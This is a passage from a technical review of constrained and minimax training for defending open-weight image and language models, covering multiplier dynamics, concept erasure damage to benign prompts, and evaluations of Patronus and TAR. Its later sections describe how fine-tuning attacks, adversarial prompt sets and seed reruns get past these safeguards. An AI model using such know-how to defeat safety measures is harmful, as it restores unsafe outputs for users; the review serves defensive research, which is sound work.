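Theory for non-convex models reverses which step size is larger. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024) studies problems in which $x$ is chosen to minimise a function $f(x,y)$ and $y$ to maximise it. The function is non-convex in $x$ and concave in $y$, and $y$ is confined to a bounded range. The Lagrangian is linear in $\lambda$, and therefore concave, so it fits this description if $\lambda$ has a maximum. The paper proves that training with two step sizes finds a stationary point of $\max_y f(x,y)$.

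Under the convergence guarantee in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2019), halving the permitted error makes the model's steps 16 times smaller. The bound on the number of gradient evaluations grows 64-fold, or 256-fold if the gradients come from random batches.

A fast multiplier also changes abruptly. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call its exact best response "bang-bang" because $\lambda$ is zero when the constraint has any slack and at its maximum when the constraint is violated by any amount. Substituting this response into the Lagrangian gives the rectified penalty that Pandit and colleagues used for language models, with the maximum $\lambda$ as its weight.

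### Responding to the trend

Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, attribute the overshoot to the way plain ascent accumulates past violations. They use proportional-integral (PI) control, a standard engineering method that also responds to how the violation is changing. If $e_t$ is the excess over the tolerance at step $t$, the simplest version is

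$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\bigl\{0,\;\lambda_t+\kappa_i\,e_t+\kappa_p\,(e_t-e_{t-1})\bigr\}$$

The constant $\kappa_i$ is the ordinary step size, and $\kappa_p$ sets how strongly $\lambda$ responds to changes in the excess. Suppose the excess falls from 0.10 to 0.06, with $\kappa_i=1$ and $\kappa_p=5$. Plain ascent would raise $\lambda$ by 0.06. PI control lowers it by 0.14, even though the model is still over the limit, because the excess is falling quickly. Positive momentum, which speeds up ordinary training, raises $\lambda$ more than plain ascent does while the violation is shrinking.

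Sohrabi and colleagues tested the rule on an image classifier whose layers could each keep at most 30% of their channels. With plain ascent, the layers ended between 5 and 28 percentage points below the limit, and test accuracy was 84.1%. With PI control, every layer ended between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 above it, and accuracy rose to 86.2%. Overshooting a fidelity limit in the same way would leave part of the tolerance unused and make the model less safe than it could have been. If $\kappa_p$ is too large, the model stops just outside the limit instead.

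Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, explain why this works. When the limit is an equality and the starting values match, PI control takes the model through exactly the same steps as an augmented Lagrangian with quadratic weight $\kappa_p$. In the game above, that amounts to adding $\frac{\kappa_p}{2}x^2$, which pulls $x$ towards zero whatever $y$ is. For inequalities such as the fidelity limit, the steps may differ, but the two methods can converge to the same solutions. The proof covers only training that starts close to a solution.

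PI control can also reach solutions on a concave front, where plain updates fail. Ramirez and colleagues used it to minimise $\cos x$ with a limit on $\sin x$, and it reached the correct solution at every limit they tried.

The equivalence requires one model step per multiplier update. If the model takes several steps per update, $\lambda$ stays frozen from the second step onwards and training minimises the plain Lagrangian again. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian in that case. They also prove that a very large $\kappa_p$ makes the problem ill-conditioned, which can slow training.

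Tuning gets harder with several constraints. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID control, which adds a third term, on a reinforcement-learning task with multiple constraints. Only a narrow range of the settings tested kept the model steadily near its limits. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more general controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. Plain ascent and PID control are special cases of this controller. The paper reports less oscillation, but its experiments were in simulated environments.

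### Optimistic updates and averaging

An optimistic update responds to the trend on both sides of the game. *Interaction Matters* (2018) gives the rule, which doubles the current gradient and subtracts the previous one. For the game above it reads

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-0.2\,y_t+0.1\,y_{t-1},\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+0.2\,x_t-0.1\,x_{t-1}$$

After the first few steps, the rule shrinks the squared distance from the solution by about 1% per step, whereas plain updates increase it by 1%. The rule requires storing a second gradient as large as the model. Applying it only to $\lambda$ requires storing one extra number, and is the same as PI control with $\kappa_p=\kappa_i$.

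Averaging the points helps because they circle the solution. According to *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), the average converges for a class of games that includes convex–concave ones, with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ steps. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many steps.

Averaging is less useful for neural networks, because averaging the weights of a cautious network and a permissive one may not produce a moderate one. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) instead keeps the models separate and picks one at random for each input. It proves that the mixture needs at most one more model than there are limits. But as with the coin flip described earlier, anyone who downloads the mixture can keep only the most permissive model.

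### The attacker moves second

The order of moves matters in the contest between defender and attacker. Suppose the attacker's success is $\sin(x+y)$, where the defender chooses $x$ and the attacker chooses $y$. The attacker can always raise the value to 1 if the defender chooses first, and the defender can always lower it to −1 if the attacker chooses first. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) uses this function to show that a game may have no Nash equilibrium, a point where neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Wherever the gradient is zero, the function is at a peak or a trough in both variables, so the defender can do better by moving away from a peak and the attacker by moving away from a trough.

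A developer who publishes a model's weights moves first, and the attacker can study the weights before responding. The relevant solution is therefore the defence that gives the lowest value of the objective function after the attacker's best response. Jin and colleagues call this a global minimax point and show that one always exists if the function is continuous and the developer's and attacker's sets of choices are both closed and bounded. Finding it is too hard in general, so they define a local version that lets the attacker respond to small changes in the defence.

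Their example is

$$f(x,y)=-x^2+5xy-y^2$$

at the point $(0,0)$. If the attacker stays at $y=0$, the defender can lower the value to −0.01 by moving to $x=0.1$. But the attacker can reply with $y=0.25$, which raises it to 0.0525. The original point is therefore a local minimax point but not a Nash equilibrium. A defender who trained only against the old attack would have mistaken the move for an improvement.

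### What the hardness results imply

In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) studied an easier target, a point where neither side can gain more than a small amount by moving a short distance. Such points always exist for smooth functions and short enough distances, but finding one is PPAD-complete. This places the task among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class that also includes computing Nash equilibria, and nobody knows a fast general method for the hardest problems in this class.

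"The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization" proves that any method relying only on function values and gradients can need exponentially many of them to find an approximate local min-max point. For ordinary minimisation, the number needed to find an approximate local minimum grows only in proportion to the accuracy required.

Their proof used coupled constraints, where one side's choice restricts the other's. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) found that, with such constraints, the problem is hard even for bilinear functions, a family that includes $xy$, if the two sides face different constraints. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, then proved that the problem remains hard without coupling, when each variable ranges from 0 to 1. They note that many algorithms converge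 at polynomial rates when the function is concave on the maximising side. The function is concave on that side in the multiplier contest, but generally not in the contest with an attacker who fine-tunes a neural network.

These are worst-case results about whole families of functions, so they don't imply that training will fail on a particular network, whose losses may have structure that makes the problem easier. They also don't imply that a model is unsafe if training stopped short of a solution, since tests can show that it resists the attacks in question. Convergence in one run doesn't contradict these results, and the run may have converged to a poor defence.

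They also don't apply directly to the training in Patronus. Its simulated attacks follow fixed procedures of 20 steps, so the average loss after them depends only on the defender's weights. Reducing that average with exact gradients would be ordinary minimisation. The first-order approximation makes cycling possible again, because the resulting update is generally not the gradient of any function. Li and colleagues' trouble with their original max–min version may have come simply from its unbounded error.

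### A weak simulated attacker

Fixing the attacker's procedure makes the optimisation easier but can make the result misleading. The simulated attack cannot do better than the best attack in $\Phi$, so the defender's loss is only a lower bound on the possible harm. A low loss may mean the defence is strong or the simulated attacker is weak.

Suppose an attack starts at a distance of 1 from weights that would produce unsafe images, and the simulated attacker takes 20 steps of size 0.01. If the attacker's loss has a curvature of 10, each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance, which leaves 0.12. If the defender's training reduces the curvature to 1, each step removes only a hundredth, which leaves 0.82. An attacker can undo this gain by using steps ten times larger, which leaves 0.12, or by taking 500 of the small steps, which leaves 0.007.

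Training makes this problem worse because it favours defences that the simulated attacker handles badly, and training for longer doesn't correct this. The efficiency guarantee that Jin and colleagues give for the outer problem requires the attacker's reply to every defence to be approximately optimal, but a short attack may be far from optimal.

A similar error arises in the multiplier contest when the inner solver only approximates the best model for a given $\lambda$. Cotter and colleagues bound the final error by the inner solver's error plus a term that shrinks with the number of rounds. If the solver can miss the minimum by 0.02, more rounds cannot bring the bound below 0.02.

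### A noisy limit

The multiplier can also respond to apparent violations caused by sampling noise. Suppose the tolerance is half a CLIP point and the drop in score varies between benign prompts with a standard deviation of 3 points. The average over a batch of 16 prompts then has a standard error of 0.75, which is larger than the tolerance. Over 1,000 prompts it would be about 0.1. PI control amplifies the noise because it multiplies the difference between two noisy measurements by $\kappa_p$.

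Noise can also bias the drop measured for the Patronus limit upwards, because the limit counts only drops. If the two models generate images from different random noise, their scores will differ even if the models are identical. If those differences have a standard deviation of 3 points, the average measured drop would be about 1.2 points, more than twice the tolerance. Starting both models from the same noise avoids this bias for identical models and should reduce it for similar ones.

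To reduce noise in a task that required equal rates of positive predictions across ten groups of people, Sohrabi and colleagues updated the multipliers only once per pass through the training data, using the exact violation over the whole set. PI control was still unstable until they replaced the current violation in the $\kappa_p$ term with a running average that kept 99% of its previous value at each update. PI control then reached 92.4% training accuracy, compared with 89% for plain ascent, and both methods reduced the largest violation from 20% to about 1.7%.

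With updates this rare, the model takes many steps between corrections, so Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien's equivalence no longer holds. A developer therefore has to choose between frequent noisy corrections and infrequent accurate ones.

### Limits that count errors

Some limits, such as one on the false-positive rate, have no useful gradient. The rate depends on a count of refusals, so a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change it. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and can't guide training.

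The usual solution is to replace the count of refused benign prompts, which has no useful slope, with a continuous surrogate. Suppose the model refuses a prompt when an internal score $z$ is above zero. The surrogate $\max\{0,1+z\}$ has a slope and is never smaller than the 0 or 1 that the prompt adds to the count. But if every benign prompt has a score of −0.9, the model refuses none of them and the surrogate still averages 0.1. Under a 5% limit on benign refusals, a multiplier based on the surrogate would therefore keep rising.

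Cotter and colleagues noticed that only the model's update needs a gradient. The multiplier's update needs just the value of the constraint. They therefore train the model on the surrogate $\tilde g$ and update the multiplier on the true quantity $g$:

$$\theta^+=\theta-\eta\,\nabla\bigl[U(\theta)+\lambda\,\tilde g(\theta)\bigr],\qquad \lambda^+=\max\{0,\;\lambda+\beta\,g(\theta^+)\}$$

This is a simplified form. In their version, the weights on the objective and the limits add up to 1, and a more elaborate rule updates them.

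The method was tested on census data with a linear model that predicted high incomes. In each of four groups, the share of actual high earners that the model identified had to be at least 95% of the share it identified overall. For Black people, the unconstrained model reached only 81.6%.

| Training | Test error | Black people | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 14.2% | 81.6% | 89.5% |
| Surrogate for both updates | 15.5% | 111% | 106% |
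| Surrogate for the model, true rate for the multiplier | 14.2% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

Using the surrogate to update both the model and the multiplier overshot the limit and increased the error. Using the true rate to update the multiplier came within a point of the limit without reducing accuracy. The model met the limit on its training data and fell slightly short only on new data. The constrained results come from mixtures of three models, and the algorithm's proof assumes a convex objective and convex surrogates, so it doesn't cover an image generator.

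The idea still suits image models, because $g$ can come from any measurement, including human judgements of finished images. But those measurements are slow and noisy. With a true false-positive rate of 1%, a sample of 100 prompts has a standard error of about one percentage point. The method also depends on the true rate falling when the surrogate does. Otherwise, $\lambda$ will rise without lowering the true rate.

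### What to log

Yu and colleagues track changes in the multiplier and how closely the model follows its limit, and Ramirez and colleagues recommend watching for a multiplier that never stops growing. A developer training a defence against fine-tuning would also need to check the simulated attacker:

| Signal to record | Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier and fidelity loss, on a fixed benign set | Both swing, with the multiplier peaking later | Multiplier step too large, or too little damping |
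| Multiplier over the whole run | It never stops growing | A limit that no model can meet, or a poor surrogate |
| Spread of the fidelity loss between batches | As large as the tolerance | Too few benign prompts per update |
| True rate and surrogate, separately | One falls and the other doesn't | A surrogate that measures the wrong thing |
| Attacker's loss at every simulated step | Still falling at the last step | A simulated attack that is too short |
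| Result of a longer attack kept out of training | Much worse than the simulated result | A defence fitted to a weak attacker |

It is also worth saving copies of the model during training, because the last one may come from either extreme of an oscillation. The developer can choose among them using the fixed benign set and the longer attack. The chosen model should then be tested on new prompts and with new attacks, because picking the best of many noisy results makes that model look better than it is.

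## Can unsafe content be removed without harming benign images?

Results on the usual benchmarks can suggest that removing unsafe content does not harm ordinary images. *Semantic Surgery* (2025), a method that acts during image generation, removed almost all nudity from images for 4,703 risky prompts, and its FID on 30,000 ordinary captions improved from 14.04 to 12.2. But few of those captions describe anything close to nudity, so the score is weak evidence about the effect on benign images of swimmers or statues.

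As calculated earlier, a model can keep the average drop in CLIP score within half a point and still produce blank images for almost one benign prompt in 32, because each blank image loses about 16 points. Those failures could include nearly every benign prompt close to the unsafe concept.

Cheng and colleagues found this kind of damage in an image classifier that had to forget aquarium fish. The DELETE method reduced accuracy on aquarium fish to zero and left it at 98.4% on the 95 unrelated classes, but accuracy on the four other fish classes fell from 100% to 3.6%. Average accuracy over all 99 classes that the classifier was meant to keep was still 94.5%.

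In *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024) measured how erasing nudity from an image model affects different concepts. They generated 200 images per concept before and after erasure and compared the CLIP scores. Scores for "naked", "men", "women" and "person" fell the most, while those for "bamboo", "garbage truck" and "a photo" barely changed. This matters for training as well as testing, because many erasure methods try to protect benign output by preserving what the model generates for a neutral prompt such as "a photo", which erasure barely affected here.

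### A lower bound from overlapping concepts

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that some damage to related concepts is unavoidable. They look at one layer of the U-Net at one denoising step and record its activation, a list of numbers that depends on the prompt. The activations of all prompts that produce a horse form the horse region, and other concepts have regions too. Their result uses four quantities:

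- **Overlap, κ.** The share of the target concept's region that other concepts' regions also cover, after thickening every region by a radius $\rho$. (Earlier, κ stood for the fidelity loss allowed per training step.)
- **Residual rate, δ.** The highest probability, over all prompts, that the erased model still draws the target.
- **Sensitivity, L.** If an activation moves by a distance $d$, the probability of drawing a given concept changes by at most $Ld$.
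- **Preservation error, γ.** The average distance that activations move on prompts for other concepts, comparing the erased model with the original.

The theorem is

$$\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{\kappa\,(1-\delta)}{L}$$

With $\kappa=0.8$, $\delta=0.05$ and $L=2$, the preservation error is at least 0.38. The proof has three steps:

1. Take a prompt that always produced the target. The erased model draws the target with a probability of at most 0.05, so the probability has fallen by at least 0.95. Since $L$ is 2, the activation must have moved by at least 0.95/2, or 0.475.
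2. Some prompts for other concepts have activations in the overlap. The proof assumes that they make up at least a share κ of all such prompts, here 80%, and that they also move by at least 0.475.
3. The other 20% can't move by less than zero, so the average is at least 0.8 × 0.475 = 0.38.

Even perfect erasure raises the bound to only 0.4, and accepting a residual rate of 50% lowers it to 0.2. The bound is zero only if there is no overlap or the erased model still generates the target every time.

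### Where the proof is weak

The problem in step 2 is that κ is a share of the target's region, while γ is an average over other concepts' prompts. An overlap can cover a large share of the region but contain only a small share of those prompts. Suppose there are 64 other concepts. Five have regions that lie inside the target's and together cover 80% of it, and the other 59 have regions far from it. Then κ is 0.8, but only 5 in 64 prompts, about 8%, fall in the overlap, so the bound drops from 0.38 to 0.037.

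Wang and colleagues state the missing link as an extra assumption in their appendix and say it holds when each concept's prompts are spread roughly evenly over its region. The example meets that condition, but the assumption still fails.

Step 2 also treats prompts near the target's region as if they were in it. A prompt within distance $\rho$ of one that always drew the target must have drawn it with a probability of at least $1-L\rho$. To bring that down to δ, its activation has to move by only $(1-\delta)/L-\rho$. Both problems disappear if $q$ is the share of benign prompts whose activations lie that close:

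$$\gamma\;\ge\;q\left(\frac{1-\delta}{L}-\rho\right)$$

With $q=0.8$ and $\rho=0.1$, the bound is 0.30. It drops below 0.004 with $q=0.01$, which might be realistic for ordinary captions. The corrected argument therefore gives a good reason to expect change on close prompts, but almost no reason to expect damage on average.

It also shows that only the prompts that sometimes produced the target have to change. If a prompt for a swimmer never led to nudity, the mathematics does not require its images to change.

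The theorem has two further limitations. First, Wang and colleagues estimated $L$ at about 0.174 by comparing different prompts in the unedited model, whereas the proof compares the original and erased models on the same prompt. The two comparisons can give very different values. For example, the decoder training in Patronus makes unsafe images blank without changing the U-Net, so the probability falls while the activation stays the same. No finite $L$ fits that case, so the bound doesn't apply to it. Second, γ measures how far an activation moves, and an activation can move without making the image any worse. $L$ only limits how much the image can change when the activation moves a given distance.

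### Thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion

The experiments are more useful than the theorem. Wang and colleagues used thirteen methods to erase dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tested each target with four kinds of prompt: direct prompts that name it, indirect prompts that only suggest it ("a jockey at the racetrack" for horses), prompts for neighbours such as donkeys, and prompts for unrelated controls such as cacti. A CLIP-based classifier gave each image one of 65 labels. The neighbour and control scores are accuracies relative to the original model, which scores 100.

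| Method | Target absent, direct prompts (%) | Target recovered, indirect prompts (%) | Neighbours | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 | 98.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 | 89.2 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

STEREO searches for inputs that bring the concept back and suppresses everything they have in common. SEOT adjusts the representation of the prompt during generation. No method averaged both above 90% on direct erasure and above 80 on neighbours. TRUST, which updates only the neurons most closely tied to the target, came closest, with 94.2% on direct erasure and 76.4 on neighbours.

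Overlap can't explain all the damage. SLD, which steers the denoising away from unwanted content, had less indirect recovery than STEREO and a neighbour score three times as high. About half of STEREO's damage to neighbours was therefore avoidable on this test, although STEREO is also built to resist adversarial prompts, which the test didn't include. SLD is no alternative for published weights because, like SEOT, it works only during generation, and anyone with the code can switch it off.

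To estimate κ, Wang and colleagues used 50 prompts per concept and counted how many of the target's activations lay close to a neighbour's. The estimate was 0.27 for castles and between 0.77 and 0.89 for the four animals. STEREO's neighbour score fell steadily as the estimate rose, from 32.0 for castles to 1.8 for dogs. On castles, where the bound is low, SEOT removed 98% and kept a neighbour score of 98.2.

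The choice of neighbours makes these results hard to interpret. The neighbours of "dog" were puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, which are all dogs. A method that removes every dog has to remove labradors, so STEREO's neighbour score of 1.8 is close to what complete erasure should give. ESD's good result on snakes (97.9% erased, with a neighbour score of 81.3) means that the model would still draw cobras and pythons when asked for them by name. Palaces and cathedrals are a better parallel to swimmers, because they are not castles. In the castle test, AdvUnlearn removed every castle on direct prompts and kept a neighbour score of 83.1, while STEREO's was 32.0. Damage to neighbours therefore looks more like a result of the method used than an unavoidable effect of erasure.

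Results for five more targets, from snakes (overlap 0.37) to cars (0.83), further weaken the link between overlap and the neighbour score. Averaged over four methods, the score fell only from 65.0 to 58.8 across that range. The methods also didn't erase these targets equally well. EraseDiff, for example, removed trees from only 32% of images.

Checks on newer models were small. On SDXL, Wang and colleagues tested one method, ESD, on three concepts, and the neighbour score fell from 90.9 to 77.1 as the estimated overlap rose. The overlap estimate for castles was 0.72 on SDXL and 0.27 on the older model. On FLUX, the estimate was near 1 even for aeroplanes and teapots, so it couldn't be used. ESD still damaged neighbours selectively on FLUX, where neighbours scored 36 to 41 and controls scored at least 95.

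All the targets were objects, and Wang and colleagues say they did not test harmful content. The size of the effect for nudity or violence has yet to be measured. Given Bui and colleagues' results, erasing nudity probably does some harm to pictures of people. Z-Erase's nearly unchanged fidelity scores are not evidence against this, because they also came from ordinary captions.

### Protecting the prompts that suffer most

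Bui and colleagues build the search for vulnerable concepts into training. At each step they look for the benign concept $c$ whose output has changed most, then update the model to protect it:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{c}\;\;L_{er}(\theta)+\lambda\,\bigl\|\epsilon_\theta(c)-\epsilon_0(c)\bigr\|^2$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta(c)$ and $\epsilon_0(c)$ are the noise predictions of the new and original models for concept $c$. The maximum replaces an average over benign concepts with the worst case, though the weight $\lambda$ is still a constant chosen by hand. When they let the search for the worst concept move freely through the space of text representations, it drifted to plain coloured backgrounds, so they restricted it to a vocabulary of real words.

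The method left exposed body parts in 3.6% of images for risky prompts, compared with 5.3% for ESD and 16.7% for the original model. It also had the best FID of the methods tested, again measured on ordinary captions. A separate test measured how well the model could still draw five kinds of object after five others were erased. The original model drew them recognisably 78.0% of the time, compared with 44.2% after erasure with the best earlier method and 55.2% with this one. Protecting the most affected concepts therefore recovered about a third of the loss seen with the best earlier method.

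Cheng and colleagues repair the damage afterwards. Their first stage forgets the target while holding the loss on unrelated data constant. Their second stage trains on the related examples, but removes from each update the parts that would change the loss on the forgotten or unrelated data. Because a steady average can hide the return of some forgotten items, as described earlier, they also sort the losses and penalise changes in the whole distribution:

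$$W_2^2=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\bar a_i-\bar b_i)^2$$

where $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are the sorted losses before and after the repair. If three forgotten items have losses of 4, 4 and 4, and these become 0.1, 4 and 7.9, the average is still 4 but the penalty is about 10.

On new pictures, accuracy on aquarium fish fell from 90% to 2.3%, while accuracy on other fish fell only from 80% to 78.2%. So a classifier can forget one class almost completely and still recognise closely related ones. Both results were weaker on photographs of faces that differed only in age and glasses, where accuracy fell to 25.5% on the forgotten group and from 89.9% to 75.1% on the similar group. Forgetting is also easier for a classifier than for an image generator, because a classifier only has to stop giving the right label.

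A more general approach gives each benign prompt its own limit and multiplier, and updates each multiplier separately by dual ascent. If one prompt loses 3 points when its limit is 0.5, its multiplier rises even if the average loss across prompts is close to zero. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, apply this to small language models. They require a high probability of refusal on every unsafe prompt and a low probability on every safe prompt, and otherwise keep the model close to a helpful reference model. They report fewer extreme violations in their tests, with performance largely preserved.

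Some individual limits will be impossible to meet, or will require giving up a lot of safety, so Hounie and colleagues relax them during training, with a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. Exceeding the limit by 2 points on one prompt then adds a penalty of 4, while exceeding it by 1 point on each of two prompts adds a total of 2, so training tends to spread the violations out. *Everywhere Learning* instead caps every multiplier at a fixed maximum. This is equivalent to a penalty proportional to the violation, and it tends to relax the limit on only a few examples. This is risky for a safety developer because those examples would be the ones where fidelity requires giving up the most safety, which probably means the swimmers. A developer who caps the multipliers should check which prompts reach the cap.

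Per-example limits also apply only to training examples. According to *Everywhere Learning*, an example's multiplier reflects how strongly its limit affects the best solution, divided by how likely the example is to appear. Rare prompts with a large effect are therefore the hardest to learn from a sample, and these may well include benign prompts that are close to unsafe ones.

Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro (2026), in *Learning Samples Importance*, train a second network to predict the multiplier from the example itself, so that it can also rate prompts it hasn't seen. On handwritten digits, the network was good at picking out the new examples whose limits would bind. On TOFU, the test with invented authors, its ranking of new examples had a correlation of −0.05 with the correct ranking, no better than chance. The TOFU experiment also placed individual limits on the examples to forget and only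 averaged over those to keep. Protecting benign prompts would require the reverse. None of these per-example experiments involved an image generator.

### Choosing the tolerance and the benign prompts

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ has no meaning without the set of prompts it applies to, so the developer should choose the prompts first. To find vulnerable prompts, the developer can do a trial run that erases the unsafe concept without any protection, compare the scores for a large vocabulary before and after, and rank the concepts by how much their scores fell. Someone has to read the list, because it will include words like "naked" that the developer doesn't want to protect.

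Wang and colleagues suggest estimating overlap on the original model, which requires no erasure. In their tests, the ranking of concepts was fairly stable, but the values were not. The estimate for castles rose from 0.27 to 0.77 when measured at an earlier denoising step. These estimates can help decide which concepts to examine, but they are too unstable to use in the formula for calculating a tolerance.

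Some benign prompts, such as one for a woman in the shower, will sometimes have produced nudity in the original model. The limit in Patronus compares the new score with the original one, so it could penalise the model for correctly changing those images. It would be better to use only the original model's acceptable images as the reference.

Close prompts then need a separate limit. A one-point limit on this group allows blank images for at most one in 16 of its prompts, even though it sounds looser. Each group also needs enough prompts to measure the drop accurately. If the drop has a standard deviation of 3 points across prompts, 400 prompts give a standard error of 0.15 points, which is small enough for a one-point limit.

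A tolerance of zero on the close group is probably a mistake. The model's outputs have to change for prompts that sometimes led to unsafe images, and forbidding any loss on those prompts could leave only models that are hardly safer than the original. Training at several tolerances and comparing the results makes more sense. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) offers a similar choice between two versions. The stronger version reduced the number of exposed body regions in the test images from 1,234 to 180, with an FID of 29.64, and the weaker one reduced it to 224, with an FID of 27.33. A developer would want the same comparison for close prompts.

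The multipliers help with the choice because each one estimates how much a small increase in tolerance would improve safety. If the multiplier is 0.2 for ordinary captions and 3 for close prompts, raising the tolerance by 0.1 points lowers the unsafe score by roughly 0.02 for ordinary captions and 0.3 for close prompts. The developer should decide whether that improvement is worth worse pictures of swimmers, and state the decision publicly.

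Some benign concepts close to the unsafe one should be kept out of training and used only for testing. *Beyond Text Prompts* shows sample images of yoga and showering to check that its nudity erasure spares them. A developer could protect yoga and swimming during training, then test the finished model on showering and statues to see whether the protection extends beyond the prompts used in training.

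## How well do the defended models hold up in tests?

### Patronus on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Li and colleagues defended one image model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and mostly tested it on sexual images. They began with attackers who only type prompts. The first set, I2P, contains 931 prompts that people wrote to trick a model into sexual images. The other two, SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion, come from programs that search for wording that gets past a defence. With five images per prompt, the attack success rates in per cent were:

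| Model | I2P | SneakyPrompt | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, undefended | 40 | 47 | 85 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, retrained on filtered data | 32 | 15 | 21 |
| SafeGen | 40 | 16 | 10 |
| SLD, strongest setting | 11 | 15 | 41 |
| ESD | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Patronus | 3 | 3 | 1 |

SafeGen fine-tunes the diffusion module to corrupt the way it represents pornography. SafeGen and the other rival methods did well on some sets of prompts and badly on others, while Patronus stayed between 1% and 3%. This makes sense because the Patronus decoder responds to the compressed image and doesn't receive the prompt. But Li and colleagues took the prompts from published collections and apparently didn't rerun the search programs against Patronus, which would have been a harder test.

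On benign captions, Patronus had an FID of 23.6 and the undefended model had 23.4, while their LPIPS scores were the same. Patronus, ESD and SafeGen each wrongly rejected 1% of benign prompts. The captions came from MS COCO, which also supplied the benign images for training the U-Net, so the test covers the kind of image that the U-Net was trained to keep generating well.

In the main fine-tuning test, Li and colleagues trained each model's U-Net on 200 captioned unsafe images and tracked the CLIP score on unsafe prompts. ESD reached 32.5 after one step and SafeGen 34.2 after ten, while Patronus stayed at around 17.5, not far above the score for a blank image. The comparison favours Patronus because it also defends the decoder, which the attack left unchanged, and ESD and SafeGen have no second defence of this kind. Even if the U-Net had fully recovered its ability to generate unsafe images,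 the decoder would still have returned blank ones.

Li and colleagues also tested each defended module separately, paired with the original version of the other. These tests are more informative, and their results are less reassuring. They measured the attacked decoder's error in reconstructing unsafe images, which is about 0.003 for the original decoder. With the Adam update rule, the error fell from 0.41 to 0.019 in 50 steps. They report that the images were still corrupted at that level, but the error had dropped by about 40% in the last ten steps, and the published table stops at step 50.

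The remaining decoder tests varied the step size, the batch size and the number of images. Each includes one run whose errors exactly match those of a run with SGD (stochastic gradient descent), a slower update rule than Adam. All these tests therefore appear to have used SGD, which had an error of 0.155 after 50 steps, eight times that of Adam. The main result is that the defence holds against attackers with fewer than 2,000 images and 500 steps, and Li and colleagues say they obtained it by extending the 2,000-image test. If they kept the same update rule, the result applies to an attacker using a slow rule, and one using a faster rule might need fewer steps.

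The attacker on the U-Net had 3,000 captioned images. LoRA made almost no progress, with an error above 1 at every size tested, which is about what a network scores when it predicts no noise. Full fine-tuning with Adam brought the error down to slightly above the original model's, so the U-Net seems to have little resistance to an attacker who can fine-tune the whole model.

Li and colleagues give no value for the tolerance $\varepsilon$, so nobody can check whether the model satisfies the limit in their equation. They didn't compare their adaptive weights with fixed ones, and they tested the model only against their own attackers. The base model dates from 2022 and anyone can download the undefended version, so the work demonstrated the method but couldn't have protected anyone.

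By one estimate, an attack on Patronus needs ten times as much data and 25 times as much computation as an attack on the earlier defences, which took 200 images and 20 steps. But 20 steps take so little computation that 25 times as much is still very little. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that even an attack of thousands of steps on a language model may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

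### TAR before and after outside testing

TAR, the language-model defence with the same two loops, has had outside testers. Tamirisa and colleagues attacked their 8-billion-parameter model in 26 ways for hazardous biology and 24 ways for the other two subjects, usually for 500 steps. The entries are percentages of correct answers, and guessing gives 25%:

| Subject | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, TAR | Hazardous, undefended | Hazardous, TAR before attack | Hazardous, TAR after attack (average) |
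|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 67.3 | 54.7 | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 68.2 | 56.5 | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2 | 60.7 | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

In biology, TAR did much better than the best competing method, which ended at 61.3% after the same attacks, but general knowledge scores fell by an average of 10.6 points. The version of TAR that protects refusals helped much less. After fine-tuning, 63.9% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training, and its score on a ten-point conversation test was 6.3 instead of 8.1.

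The first release of the paper had gone further, claiming resistance for up to 5,000 steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three of the original biology attacks with the original code. They ran each attack five times and changed only the random seed, which sets the order of the training examples. In the published results, two of the three attacks had failed completely and the third had reached about 45%. In the reruns, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%.

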